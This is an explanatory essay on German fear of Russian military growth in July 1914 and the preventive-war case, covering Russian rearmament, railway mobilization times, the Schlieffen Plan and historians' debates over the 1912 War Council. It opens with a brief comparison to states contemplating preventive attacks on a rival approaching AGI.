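# German fear of Russian power in July 1914: the preventive war case and its comparison with AGI

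## What happened in July 1914 and what a preventive war is

The July Crisis of 1914 was the five weeks of diplomacy and military preparation between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, on 28 June and the outbreak of the First World War in early August. It began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and neighbouring Serbia, and ended with Germany at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain. Historians still dispute why German leaders risked this war. One explanation is that they feared Russia, which was enlarging and re-equipping its army under the Great Programme, a plan due for completion around 1917. According to 1914-1918-Online, an encyclopedia of the war, the German General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much hope of winning. If German leaders fought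 in 1914 because they thought 1917 would be worse, they fought a preventive war, which is a war that a state starts because it expects to become weaker and to be in danger as a result.

The same reasoning could apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A government that saw a rival getting close to AGI might decide to act while it still could, as German leaders may have decided about Russia. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant path from the AGI race to war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI almost as this report does. Mueller's definition adds the ability to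 improve itself autonomously, which would make the change in power more abrupt.

### The two blocs and the crisis

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. France and Russia had a military alliance, and Britain had a looser understanding with both; the three were called the Entente. Many Germans saw their country as encircled. Britain's looser commitment mattered a good deal at the end of July, because no alliance treaty obliged it to fight beside France and Russia, and nobody in Paris, St Petersburg or Berlin could be sure that it would.

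Austria-Hungary ruled many nationalities, including millions of South Slavs. Serbia had grown much larger through the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and Serbian nationalists hoped to unite the South Slavs, including those under Habsburg rule. The archduke's killer, Gavrilo Princip, was a Bosnian Serb whose group had got its weapons through a secret society of Serbian officers. Leaders in Vienna wanted to use the murder to break Serbia, but Russia regarded itself as Serbia's protector, so they first asked Germany for backing. On 5 July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever measures it chose against Serbia, a commitment that historians call the "blank cheque".

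| Date (1914) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 June | Princip shoots Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo, in Bosnia. |
| 5–6 July | Germany gives Austria-Hungary the blank cheque. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum and allows 48 hours for a reply. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations. |
| 26 July | Britain proposes a mediation conference, which comes to nothing. |
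| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization. |
| 30 July | Tsar Nicholas II authorizes general mobilization for the next day. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. Germany and France order general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
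| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

General mobilization means calling up a country's whole army and moving it to its war positions; partial mobilization covers only some districts. Chronologies of the crisis differ on two events. LibreTexts' *July Crisis* dates the partial mobilization of four Russian districts to 26 July, but Russia began preparatory measures that day and ordered the partial mobilization on 29 July. A textbook timeline in Perlego's *July Crisis* describes Serbia as rejecting key parts of the ultimatum, while the Open University's *The July Crisis* describes it as meeting almost all the demands. Both descriptions are fair, because Serbia gave way on most points but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil.

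### The people in Berlin

Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, commanded the armed forces and appointed the head of government. Only his office connected the military and civilian halves of the state, and he was badly suited to coordinating them. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor since 1909, led the government and answered to the Kaiser rather than to parliament. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, ran German diplomacy under Bethmann. Kurt Riezler, a young official, was Bethmann's aide and confidant, and his diary is one of the most quoted and most disputed sources on the crisis.

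Helmuth von Moltke was Chief of the General Staff. He is called "the Younger" to distinguish him from his uncle of the same name, who held the same post when Prussia and its allies beat France in 1870–71. The younger Moltke wrote the war plan and would direct the army once fighting began, but in peacetime he had little formal power and could ask for a war but not order one.

Germany's civilian leaders had turned down earlier military requests for preventive war without much trouble. The elder Moltke asked Chancellor Otto von Bismarck for one in 1875 and 1887, and Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Alfred von Schlieffen, the younger Moltke's predecessor, made a similar demand in 1905, which 1914-1918-Online gives as the probable reason for his dismissal soon afterwards. German generals had therefore called for war before Russia or France grew stronger well before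 1914, and a belligerent remark from the younger Moltke is evidence of his own views. Explaining the German government's decisions also requires evidence about Bethmann and the Kaiser.

### The Schlieffen Plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and lacked the troops to attack both at once. In a memorandum of December 1905, Schlieffen proposed sending most of the army west first. It would march through Belgium and the Netherlands to get around the French border fortresses and destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then cross Germany by rail to attack Russia.

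The order of the two campaigns made sense only if Russia mobilized slowly. A small force would have to hold the eastern border for those forty days, and it could do so only while the Russian army was still assembling across enormous distances on a thin railway network. In 1905 this was a safe assumption, since Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. From about 1910, however, German intelligence officers could see that Russia was mobilizing faster, which left Germany less time to beat France.

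Moltke kept the basic idea but changed the details. He left the Netherlands out of the invasion so that Germany could still trade through Dutch ports if it was blockaded. The narrower route meant that his troops had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start of the war. In 1913 he dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east. After that, Germany's only plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. As a result, a dispute over Serbia led Germany to invade Belgium a week after Austria-Hungary declared war.

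### Preventive war, pre-emptive attack and conquest

In *Preventive War*, a survey of the concept, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". A state sees an adversary rising and fears a weaker bargaining position, growing demands, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. It fights to stop the shift in power, and the dispute that sets off the war is secondary. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 was at least partly preventive, because Japanese leaders feared how much force Russia could bring to East Asia once the Trans-Siberian Railway was complete.

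A state attacks pre-emptively, rather than preventively, when it believes the enemy will strike within days or weeks and wants the advantage of striking first. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Levy distinguishes pre-emption from prevention by what leaders want. A leader who pre-empts would prefer no war but feels there is no choice, while a leader acting preventively wants the war soon so as not to face it later. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not.

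In a war of conquest, the attacker wants something the victim has. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 for its oil and territory, and Kuwait was never going to become a military threat to Iraq. A government can have both conquest and prevention as motives, since one that fears decline may also want new provinces. But a state bent on conquest has reason to fight whenever it thinks it can win, while a state with only a preventive motive would have no reason to fight if its rival stopped growing.

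In 1914 German leaders had two reasons for haste, one measured in years and the other in days. The first was the fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917, which is a preventive motive. The second arose from the Schlieffen Plan once Russia began general mobilization on 31 July, because each day Germany waited let the Russian army assemble while the German army had not yet moved against France. This second reason looks more like the motive for a pre-emptive attack. It can explain why Germany declared war on 1 August, but it does little to explain why Bethmann and the Kaiser had backed Austria-Hungary on 5 July, when no army was mobilizing.

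The order of mobilization does not settle the motive either. A government that wants a preventive war may prefer to provoke the other side into moving first, so that the other side takes the blame at home and abroad. Levy gives Germany in 1914 as an example. Following the historian Fritz Fischer, he holds that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

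Levy ties preventive war to a shift in military power. The historian Paul Schroeder would also include a war to rescue an international order that seems about to break down, but Levy thinks this groups together too many different things. Levy's narrower definition is more useful for judging German fear of Russia. It excludes wars driven only by anxiety about prestige or the general state of Europe, but it allows the rising threat to come from more than one country. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they could not beat Russia and France together.

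The other choice concerns force short of war. Mueller deliberately uses a looser term, "preventive attack", which covers sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination as well as missile strikes. Much of the discussion of preventive action against AGI is about attacks of this kind, on data centres or on the models themselves. In 1914 the only way to halt Russia's growth by force was a European war.

### Four things to show

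Almost any war has some leader on record as saying that it had better come soon. For 1914 to count as a preventive war on Germany's side, the evidence has to support four claims:

1. German leaders believed that Germany was declining in military power relative to its rivals.
2. They expected that those rivals would later attack Germany or use their strength to coerce it.
3. They thought that Germany could still win a war in 1914.
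4. These beliefs changed what they decided.

The first three are close to the factors in Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. Levy suggested there that the strength of the motive depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how they rate their chances of victory.

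Decline alone does not produce war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Leaders' responses also depend on whether they think the decline will last. Levy argues that British governments in the mid-1930s appeased Germany largely because they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Showing that Germany acted preventively therefore requires evidence that German leaders described Russia's growth as something they could not reverse or offset without war, for example by enlarging their army or reaching a settlement with one of the Entente powers.

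The second claim includes coercion because a stronger Russia might have got its way without fighting. If German leaders expected Russian threats to force them to give up Austria-Hungary's position in the Balkans, they had a preventive motive even without expecting a Russian invasion.

The third claim is less strict than it looks. Weaker states seldom start preventive wars, but Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when its leaders saw only bad options and thought waiting was the worst of them. Moltke may have reasoned similarly. He doubted Schlieffen's view that France would fall within weeks and came to expect a long war, but he could still think Germany's chances were better in 1914 than they would be in 1917. A preventive motive requires leaders to believe that their chances are better now than later, and to have enough hope of winning now that the gamble seems worthwhile.

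The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, because a belief can be sincere without affecting a decision. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and he reserves the term "preventive war" for cases where it was the primary cause. It helps to ask whether the same men would have made the same decisions if they had expected Russia to be no stronger in 1917 than in 1914.

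The historian William Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, shows how the first three beliefs could be present while the fourth claim stays in doubt. On his account, Bethmann thought on 5 July that if a European war had to come, it would be better in 1914 than several years later, but he did not think such a war probable. He was aiming first at a diplomatic or military success in the Balkans. When the larger war became probable in late July, he and the Kaiser tried to modify their promise to Austria-Hungary. Levy and Mulligan can agree about what Bethmann feared, but Levy thinks German leaders wanted the war, while Mulligan thinks they accepted the risk of it.

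## Russian rearmament and railways: the figures and the German war plan

When Schlieffen wrote his memorandum in December 1905, Russia had lost fifteen battleships to Japan, and its army was about to spend several years restoring order at home. According to 1914-1918-Online's account of German and British war planning, he was using an opportunity he could not have foreseen in the 1890s, because Germany could send its whole army against France only if Russia was unable to fight. The plan Germany still held in 1914 thus depended on a Russian weakness that was unlikely to last. Much of the German fear about 1917 concerned what would happen to this plan once Russia had recovered.

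### The recovery after 1905

1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* describes two waves of Russian reform. Between 1905 and 1908 the government mostly rearranged the high command. From 1909 the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had reserve units train alongside the regular army, sped up railway building and modernized the western fortresses. Some of his changes made Russia less dangerous to Germany in the short run. He moved 128 infantry battalions from the border provinces into the interior, and under the 1910 war plan the army would have assembled well behind the frontier and stayed on the defensive.

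*Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (Roads to the Great War, 2025) summarizes the German intelligence estimate for 1911, which noted great Russian efforts to speed up mobilization and deployment. The same account mentions two good harvests, the first budget surplus in many years, better army discipline, and an order for 180 heavy guns of French design.

Russian army spending rose from £39.4 million in 1904 to £75.8 million in 1913, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, but the peacetime army grew only from 1.1 million men to 1.3 million. More of the money went into equipment and organization than into additional troops, so anyone abroad who counted divisions would have missed most of the buildup.

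### The Great Programme

The Great Programme would add the men. Historians give it different dates because it was approved in stages. The Council of Ministers agreed to Sukhomlinov's outline plan, and the tsar approved it in October 1913. The ministries then took more than half a year to settle the details. Final approval came on 24 June 1914 by the Russian calendar (7 July in the rest of Europe), so some accounts call it a programme of June 1914.

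By the western calendar, the programme became law the day after Germany finished giving Austria-Hungary its blank cheque, so the law cannot have prompted the German decision. But the plan had already worried Berlin for months, and Moltke was pressing for more German troops in the spring of 1914. The usual completion date of 1917 is also approximate. The programme was to take four years, so it would have ended in late 1917 if it began with the tsar's approval, or in mid-1918 if it began when the law passed.

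Russia's peacetime army was to reach 1,885,000 men by 1917. 1914-1918-Online's survey of the arms race calls this a rise of 45 per cent, which is right from a base of 1.3 million men in 1913. But a 1912 law was already enlarging the army, and 1914-1918-Online's *Civil-Military Relations during World War I (Russian Empire)* gives its strength just before mobilization in 1914 as 1,423,000. By July 1914, then, Russia had already made part of the increase that German leaders feared, and the army had to grow by about a third to reach the 1917 target.

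Russia planned to raise its yearly intake of recruits from about 455,000 to about 585,000. In the long run this mattered more than the size of the peacetime army, because conscripts joined the reserve after their service and were recalled if war broke out. An extra 130,000 recruits a year would have given Russia over a million more trained reservists within a decade, but hardly any of them would have been available by 1917.

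Russia also planned to have 8,358 quick-firing field guns, against the 6,004 that Germany had in 1914. But Russia had to spread its guns over a much larger army, so each German corps would still have had more artillery than a Russian one. Moltke took some comfort from this.

### The army laws of 1912 and 1913

Russia was not arming alone. The table sets the main increases side by side.

| Country | Measure | Peacetime strength |
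| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Army law of 1912 | 612,557 in 1911; 646,321 in 1912 |
| Germany | Army law of 1913 | 811,000 in 1914 |
| France | No comparable increase in 1912 | 593,556 in 1911; 611,709 in 1912 |
| France | Law of 1913, extending service from two years to three | 850,000 in 1914 |
| Russia | Law of 1912 | 1,300,000 in 1913; 1,423,000 in 1914 |
| Russia | Great Programme | 1,885,000 planned for 1917 |

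It is hard to say which side was responding to the other. Moltke began to demand a much larger army at the end of 1912, mainly because of what Russia was doing. Germany then raised its army spending by half, from £52.1 million in 1912 to £78.3 million in 1913, slightly more than Russia spent. 1914-1918-Online treats the French law and the Great Programme as responses to this German and Austrian build-up. If that is right, the expansion Moltke had asked for in 1912 partly caused the Russian threat he saw in 1914.

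The same figures allow a rough test of whether 1914 was Germany's best moment. In 1911 France and Russia together had about 2.0 peacetime soldiers for every German or Austro-Hungarian one. By the summer of 1914 German and Austrian increases had cut this to about 1.7. If the Great Programme had run to schedule and the other three armies had stayed the same size, the ratio would have risen to about 2.1 in 1917.

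The figure dipped to its lowest point in 1914. But 2.1 is barely worse than 2.0, and in 1911 Germany had gone through a whole summer of crisis over Morocco without going to war. Peacetime strength is a crude measure, since it doesn't account for reserves, quality, or the Russian troops who had to stay in the Caucasus and Asia. These numbers alone can't justify the General Staff's estimate for 1917, which also depends on how fast the Russians would arrive.

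### Railways and French money

Armies of this period went to war in two stages. Reservists first reported to their depots to collect uniforms and weapons, and trains then carried the complete units to the frontier. Distance slowed Russia at both stages, but by 1914 it had seven main railway lines running to its western borders.

Since the alliance began, France had wanted Russia to assemble its army faster. *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (Luntinen, 1984) follows the talks between the two general staffs from 1890. The Russian chief of staff, Nikolai Obruchev, told his French counterpart that Russia would send its main forces against Austria-Hungary whatever Germany did. The French wanted Russia to send as many men as possible against Germany, to keep German troops away from France, and they knew that Russia would be slower to assemble than either of its enemies. The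 resulting convention committed Russia to fielding 700,000 to 800,000 men.

France encouraged Russia to build railways by lending it money. Mental Floss, a popular history and trivia magazine, puts French loans to the Russian state and state-backed industry at 10.5 billion francs by 1914, about four-fifths of Russia's foreign debt. Large sums were for ten mainly military railway lines. Under a 1913 agreement, Russia could raise up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years, provided that it built lines the French and Russian general staffs wanted and enlarged its army. The agreement therefore linked the railway loans to the Great Programme.

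The historian David Stevenson regards this railway building as an arms race in its own right, alongside the better-known races in battleships and soldiers. The title of his *War by timetable?* (1999) comes from A. J. P. Taylor's phrase for the idea that mobilization schedules dragged Europe into war in 1914. Railways may also have mattered more gradually, in the years before anyone mobilized. Each new Russian line slightly reduced the time available for the German plan, and the German General Staff could estimate when too little would be left.

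### How long each side needed

In 1906 German intelligence estimated that Russia would need thirty days to mobilize. The Russian General Staff itself calculated sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. Germany needed twelve days to get its forces ready against Russia, and Austria-Hungary needed sixteen. On paper, Russia had gone from weeks behind Germany to a few days behind, and had caught up with Austria-Hungary.

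Russia was less ready than it appeared on paper. Its main force was getting faster, but troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan now needed forty days to reach the front, longer than before. Russia could start fighting after two weeks, but its army would still be arriving a month later. In *The Eastern Front 1914–1917*, the historian Norman Stone gives a projection for 1917 of about eighteen days for close to a hundred divisions, only about three days behind Germany. This is longer than the 1913 figure, but it covers a far larger part of the army. The new railways would have made the first Russian attack much heavier, even if it came no earlier.

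Schlieffen had allowed about forty days from mobilization to victory in France. The remaining column is calculated by subtraction, assuming both sides start mobilizing on the same day.

| Figure | Days Russia needed | Days from then until day 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German estimate, 1906 | 30 | 10 |
| Russian calculation, 1911 | 16–18 | 22–24 |
| Russian calculation, 1913 | 13–15 | 25–27 |
| Projection for 1917 | about 18, for most of the army | about 22 |

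### What an early Russian attack does to a forty-day campaign

On the 1906 figure, the Russians are ready on day 30 and still have to march into East Prussia, the German province that jutted out along the Baltic coast. The small German force there has to delay them for about ten days before France falls, and then for another week or more while trains bring the victorious army across Germany. It can retreat slowly and give up some ground, so the risk is real but bearable.

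With the figure for 1913, the same small force faces the Russians alone from about day 14. It has to hold out for nearly four weeks until the expected victory in France, and for about five until help arrives in strength. If it fails, Germany loses East Prussia, and a Russian army might advance from Poland towards Berlin, about 300 kilometres from the border. This assumes that the French campaign finishes on time, which most senior German officers, including the younger Moltke, doubted.

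Germany could have made the delay safer by leaving more troops in the east. But those troops would have had to come from the attack on France, and the forty days were plausible only if that attack was overwhelmingly strong. A weaker attack would have taken longer, and a longer campaign would have required an even larger force in the east. Germany also could not save much time in the west, because the men had to walk through Belgium and northern France after leaving their trains in the Rhineland.

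The General Staff could still shorten only the time before the campaign began. This helps explain why Moltke had so little patience with negotiation once Russia mobilized. The Russian rules for a "period preparatory to war", which the tsar approved in March 1913, were also a problem for Germany for this reason. They let Russia take preliminary steps before it ordered any mobilization, so the Germans might date the start of Russian preparations several days too late.

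Russian planners had noticed the same gap. Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general of the Russian General Staff, believed that a German attack on Paris would give Russia about sixty days to campaign in East Prussia. Other generals wanted to concentrate on Austria-Hungary. In early 1912 they compromised on a plan to start attacking both before mobilization was complete.

That decision damaged the German plan at least as much as any railway did. Two years earlier, Russia had planned to gather its forces in the interior and defend itself. It now planned to attack Germany early with whatever forces were ready, a change that required no new track.

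The General Staff made small adjustments. Moltke strengthened the fortifications in East Prussia, but he sent eight newly formed divisions west to protect Alsace-Lorraine. Despite his doubts, he kept the attack on France. 1914-1918-Online suggests he did so because a march through Belgium and northern France would at least capture some of the richest industrial regions in Europe, which would be useful in a long war. By that reasoning, failing to win in forty days would be bad for Germany but not fatal, unless the Russians had broken through in the meantime.

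### The eastern plan that Moltke dropped

In 1913 Moltke dropped the alternative plan, the "great eastern deployment", which would have sent most of the army against Russia while a smaller force defended the frontier with France.

There was a case for dropping the eastern deployment plan. France was Russia's ally and would probably fight anyway. Schlieffen had thought a quick victory over Russia was impossible, because its armies could retreat almost without limit. Keeping two complete railway plans up to date also took a lot of work. 1914-1918-Online's article on German war planning points out that the civilian leadership explicitly approved the General Staff's operational plans, so Moltke did not simply impose his plan on the government.

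Still, Moltke dropped the eastern deployment plan at an odd time, in the year when the Russian General Staff cut its mobilization time to about two weeks. The plan was well suited to a Russia that mobilized quickly. French fortresses and modern firepower favoured the defender, so the German army could have stood on the defensive in the west and met the Russians near the border. Once the plan was gone, every improvement to the Russian railways counted fully against Germany, because its only remaining plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly.

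The General Staff's estimate for 1917 could mean that Germany could not win a war after that year, or only that its existing war plan could not work. The figures give much more support to the second reading. A Germany that defended itself in the west might have survived a stronger Russia for quite a long time. But it would have had little prospect of a quick victory over anyone, so this option did not appeal to Moltke, who feared a long war.

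### How accurate the fear was

The Germans were broadly right about what Russia was building. The men, guns and railway lines were in Russia's plans, France was providing money, and Russian mobilization had become faster. It is much less clear that these changes would have produced an army Germany could not beat.

Russia's finances were one weakness, since it depended on French lenders and was paying for a fleet as well as an army. In 1913 it spent £11.1 million on building warships, almost as much as Germany, but had yet to complete a single modern battleship. The economic historian Peter Gatrell, in *Government, Industry and Rearmament in Russia, 1900–1914* (1994), describes a rearmament that was large and real and brought heavy industry a great deal of work, but also ministries that competed for funds and a government that bought weapons without preparing the economy for a long war. The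 Great Programme didn't prepare for a long war either. It concentrated on first-line troops because its planners believed the opening battles would decide everything.

Training and command were another weakness. On 25 March 1914 the German army completed an evaluation of Russian training, which Weapons and Warfare's *German 1914 Evaluation of Russian Training* describes. Each German corps had its own training ground of about 64 square kilometres, big enough for whole divisions to manoeuvre and fire live ammunition. One Russian corps had 12 square kilometres, and near Warsaw seventy Russian batteries had to practise at once on 57 square kilometres. So the German army had evidence of Russian shortcomings in the same months when its chief was most alarmed. Russian staff officers also had doubts about their army, and until 1912 their plans rested on what one historian calls "strategic pessimism"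 about fighting Germany.

The war then tested the forecasts, at least for the army of 1914. Russian troops invaded East Prussia on 17 August, the eighteenth day of their mobilization, so the forecasts of Russian speed had been about right. They had seventeen and a half infantry divisions and eight and a half cavalry divisions, against Germany's fifteen and one. Russia's advantage was much smaller than the size of its army would suggest, because it had sent most of its strength against Austria-Hungary, as Obruchev had said it would.

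The German commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, panicked and threatened to retreat behind the Vistula. Moltke replaced him and sent two corps east from the attack on France. Before they arrived, the Germans had used their railways to mass against one of the two Russian armies and had destroyed it at Tannenberg. Steinberg (2015), in *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*, blames the defeat mainly on the Russian front commander, Yakov Zhilinskii, who failed to coordinate his two armies and did not know where the Germans were.

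The German plan failed in the west instead. On 9 September, the thirty-ninth day of mobilization, the German armies in France began to retreat from the river Marne. The two missing corps may have contributed, but 1914-1918-Online also cites poor communications and exhausted troops, and the army was short of far more divisions than those two corps contained. The General Staff had worried for years that Russia would attack too soon for the small force in the east to hold, but that force won.

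The fear had some basis. Russia beat the Austro-Hungarians badly in the same weeks, and *Russian Empire* (Sanborn 2014) describes a Russian army with a mixed record that remained dangerous until the middle of 1917. An invasion of East Prussia with the forces planned for 1917 would have been considerably heavier. But better railways would not have improved Russia's generals, and Zhilinskii's mistakes suggest that Russia might have handled a larger army no more skilfully.

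Russia's internal order is the hardest part to judge. The country collapsed in revolution in 1917, the year in which the General Staff had expected it to be strongest. But three years of war contributed heavily to the collapse, so it is weak evidence of how stable Russia would have been at peace. The evidence from 1914 is mixed. Large strikes broke out in St Petersburg in July, but 96 per cent of the men called up in the mobilization reported for duty, and no antiwar strikes followed.

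These weaknesses were no secret, yet they carried little weight in Berlin. The political scientist William Wohlforth offers one explanation in *The Perception of Power* (1987). He compares what European governments thought of Russian strength with the measures scholars use today, and finds that the two often differed. After 1905 governments rated Russia very low, but by 1914 they were judging it by where it seemed to be heading. It was easy to project the number of soldiers and railway lines three years ahead, but nobody could do the same for the quality of Russian generals or the loyalty of Russian workers.

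*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) includes a disagreement about how reasonable the fear was. The political scientist Robert Jervis thinks that German worries about a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable. The historian Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it was stronger. Jervis's view is well supported on Russian capacity, but Schuker's objection is about Russian intentions, which the railway figures do not measure.

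### Whether Germany could have kept up

In *The Pity of War* (1998), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that Germany could have matched its rivals by spending more. It spent about 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence, a smaller share than either France or Russia. Another one per cent of national income would have been very roughly £25–30 million a year, around a third of the German army budget for 1913.

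Germany also had enough men for a larger army. France called up nearly everyone who was fit to serve, while Germany left many eligible conscripts untrained. In the 1890s Germany had a population 50% larger than France's but a smaller standing army. Ferguson concludes, paradoxically, that a more militarist Germany with a bigger army might have felt safe enough to avoid war in 1914.

One weakness in this argument is that it assumes France and Russia would not have responded. They had answered the German law of 1913 with increases of their own, and they might well have answered the next one. Russia had the larger population, so Germany could have ended up spending more and still having the same fears a few years later. A bigger army might also have made German leaders bolder in a crisis. But Ferguson needs only to show that an alternative to war existed, and he makes a good case on the economics.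 Germany was richer than Russia and taxed itself less heavily for defence.

The obstacles were political. The German states kept most of the income tax, and until 1913 the central government relied mainly on consumption taxes, plus borrowing. The fleet, which did nothing to hold off Russia, took about £24 million in 1913. The army was also divided about its growth. For years the Prussian War Ministry resisted the General Staff's demands, partly to save money and partly because it thought a larger army would be a worse one. Many officers also disliked the prospect of commissioning more men from outside the traditional officer class.

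Most of these obstacles were overcome in 1913, when the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted for the largest army increase in its history and funded it partly with the first national taxes on wealth. But this left much less goodwill for another increase. By May 1914, when Moltke wanted one and now favoured calling up every fit man, the left would not accept more taxes on consumption and the right was still protesting bitterly against the taxes on wealth. He appealed to the Kaiser without success.

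## What German leaders wrote and said at the time

After Moltke failed to get a larger army in May 1914, the remaining remedy was to fight while the odds were still tolerable, as German generals had proposed several times before. What he and his colleagues wrote before the war is better evidence of their thinking than their memoirs, because they did not yet have a defeat to explain. It still needs careful handling, because generals exaggerated threats to get troops, envoys could report only what their contacts chose to tell them, and ministers wrote letters to win arguments.

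### Earlier calls for war, 1875 to 1905

In 1875 the elder Moltke wanted to attack France, which was rebuilding its army faster than he had expected after its defeat in 1871. In 1887, as Russia moved troops into Poland, he proposed a winter campaign against it alongside Austria-Hungary. In 1905 Schlieffen's target was again France, which Russia could not help at the time. Each time the general assumed that war was coming and argued only about the date.

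Bismarck rejected that assumption. He held that no statesman could see far enough ahead to know that a war was inevitable, so none had the right to start one for that reason. He turned out to be right, since France did not attack Germany after 1875 and Russia did not attack it after 1887.

### The "War Council" of December 1912

In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its allies beat the Ottoman Empire in the First Balkan War, and Serbia demanded a strip of the Adriatic coast. Austria-Hungary refused to allow this, and Germany supported the refusal. On 28 November Bethmann told the leaders of the larger German states that Germany must stand by Austria-Hungary if it had to fight, for whatever reason, for its position as a great power. He made the same commitment in the Reichstag on 2 December. The next day Lord Haldane, a British minister, warned Prince Karl Max von Lichnowsky, the German ambassador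 in London, that Britain would not let Germany crush France.

The Kaiser read Lichnowsky's report on the morning of Sunday 8 December, lost his temper, and summoned Moltke and three admirals to the palace. Bethmann was not there. One of the admirals, Georg Alexander von Müller, described the meeting in his diary. The Kaiser said that Austria-Hungary must deal firmly with the Serbs, and that Germany would have to fight if Russia supported them. Moltke thought war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better", but he wanted the press to make a war against Russia more popular first.

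Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Navy Office, asked for a delay of a year and a half. The navy was still widening the Kiel Canal so that its largest battleships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it was building a submarine base on the island of Heligoland. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would meanwhile get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

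Moltke's reply is a plain statement of the preventive argument, recorded by a man who was present. Moltke gave it ten months before the tsar approved the outline of the Great Programme, so he was already convinced that Germany's position would worsen with time. The programme later gave him larger figures to support his case.

The historian Fritz Fischer based much of his *War of Illusions* (1969) on this meeting. He argued that the Kaiser and his officers decided there to fight France and Russia but postponed the war until the navy was ready. The dates fit, since a year and a half from December 1912 is June 1914, and the navy finished widening the canal that summer.

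Very few historians still accept this. In *Beginning the Great War*, a round-table discussion (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), the historian Thomas Otte points out that Bethmann missed the meeting and later mocked it as the Kaiser "playing war again". Germany made no systematic preparations for war in the following months and drew up no joint plan with Austria-Hungary.

John Röhl, another participant, found the evidence for the meeting and passed it to Fischer, but he thinks Fischer misread it. He believes German leaders had decided in November to fight if Russia came to Serbia's aid, but backed away on 8 December because Britain would join in. He still considers the meeting valuable evidence of how German leaders thought, and Levy broadly agrees with him.

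Historians who play the meeting down often quote Müller's verdict that the result amounted to almost nothing. Röhl says that the editor of Müller's diary falsified the printed version. In the original, Müller also complained that Moltke wanted war soon but had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start a war in which Germany had right on its side. The outcome disappointed Müller, so his verdict is poor evidence that the officers were harmless.

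Röhl is less convincing about preparations for war. He cites Clemens von Delbrück, Bethmann's deputy, who complained that he had his hands full "preparing for a possible mobilisation". But Delbrück said this in November 1912, before the meeting, so he was probably talking about that month's crisis.

Röhl has a better argument about the army law of 1913. Two days after the meeting, Field Marshal Colmar von der Goltz told Bethmann that such a large increase implied "the firm intention of striking soon". Germany's rivals would respond by enlarging their own armies, so the law would give Germany only a short period of advantage. The peacetime figures for 1911 to 1917 fit that pattern, with Germany and Austria-Hungary least outnumbered in the summer of 1914, but they don't prove that the government intended to use the advantage.

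### Bethmann's memorandum and Fischer's retreat

Fischer also claimed that Bethmann came to share the soldiers' view and told the Kaiser that the nation needed psychological preparation for a great war. His evidence was a memorandum that Bethmann wrote on 14 December 1912. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote the main article in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, checked the memorandum and found something quite different.

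The Kaiser had asked the army and navy for proposals to close the gaps in Germany's defences. Most of the memorandum records what the war minister and Tirpitz told Bethmann about them. Bethmann then noted his own answer, that the proposals seemed "entirely unfeasible" at first glance. He told both men not to commit themselves to the Kaiser behind his back and said he would not tolerate press agitation for their projects.

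Stephen Schuker, who defends Fischer in the same forum, concedes that Fischer should have left out the words "energetic pro-war policy". He thinks the rest is a dispute over wording, because Bethmann had by then got used to the prospect of war. He also suggests that a motive for the memorandum was Bethmann's wish for a much larger army, which required him to calm the Kaiser, manage the public and make the navy wait. This is plausible, since the army got its increase in 1913 and Bethmann blocked the new naval bill. If so, the memorandum is about budgets and access to the Kaiser, and Fischer could not use it to prove a decision for war.

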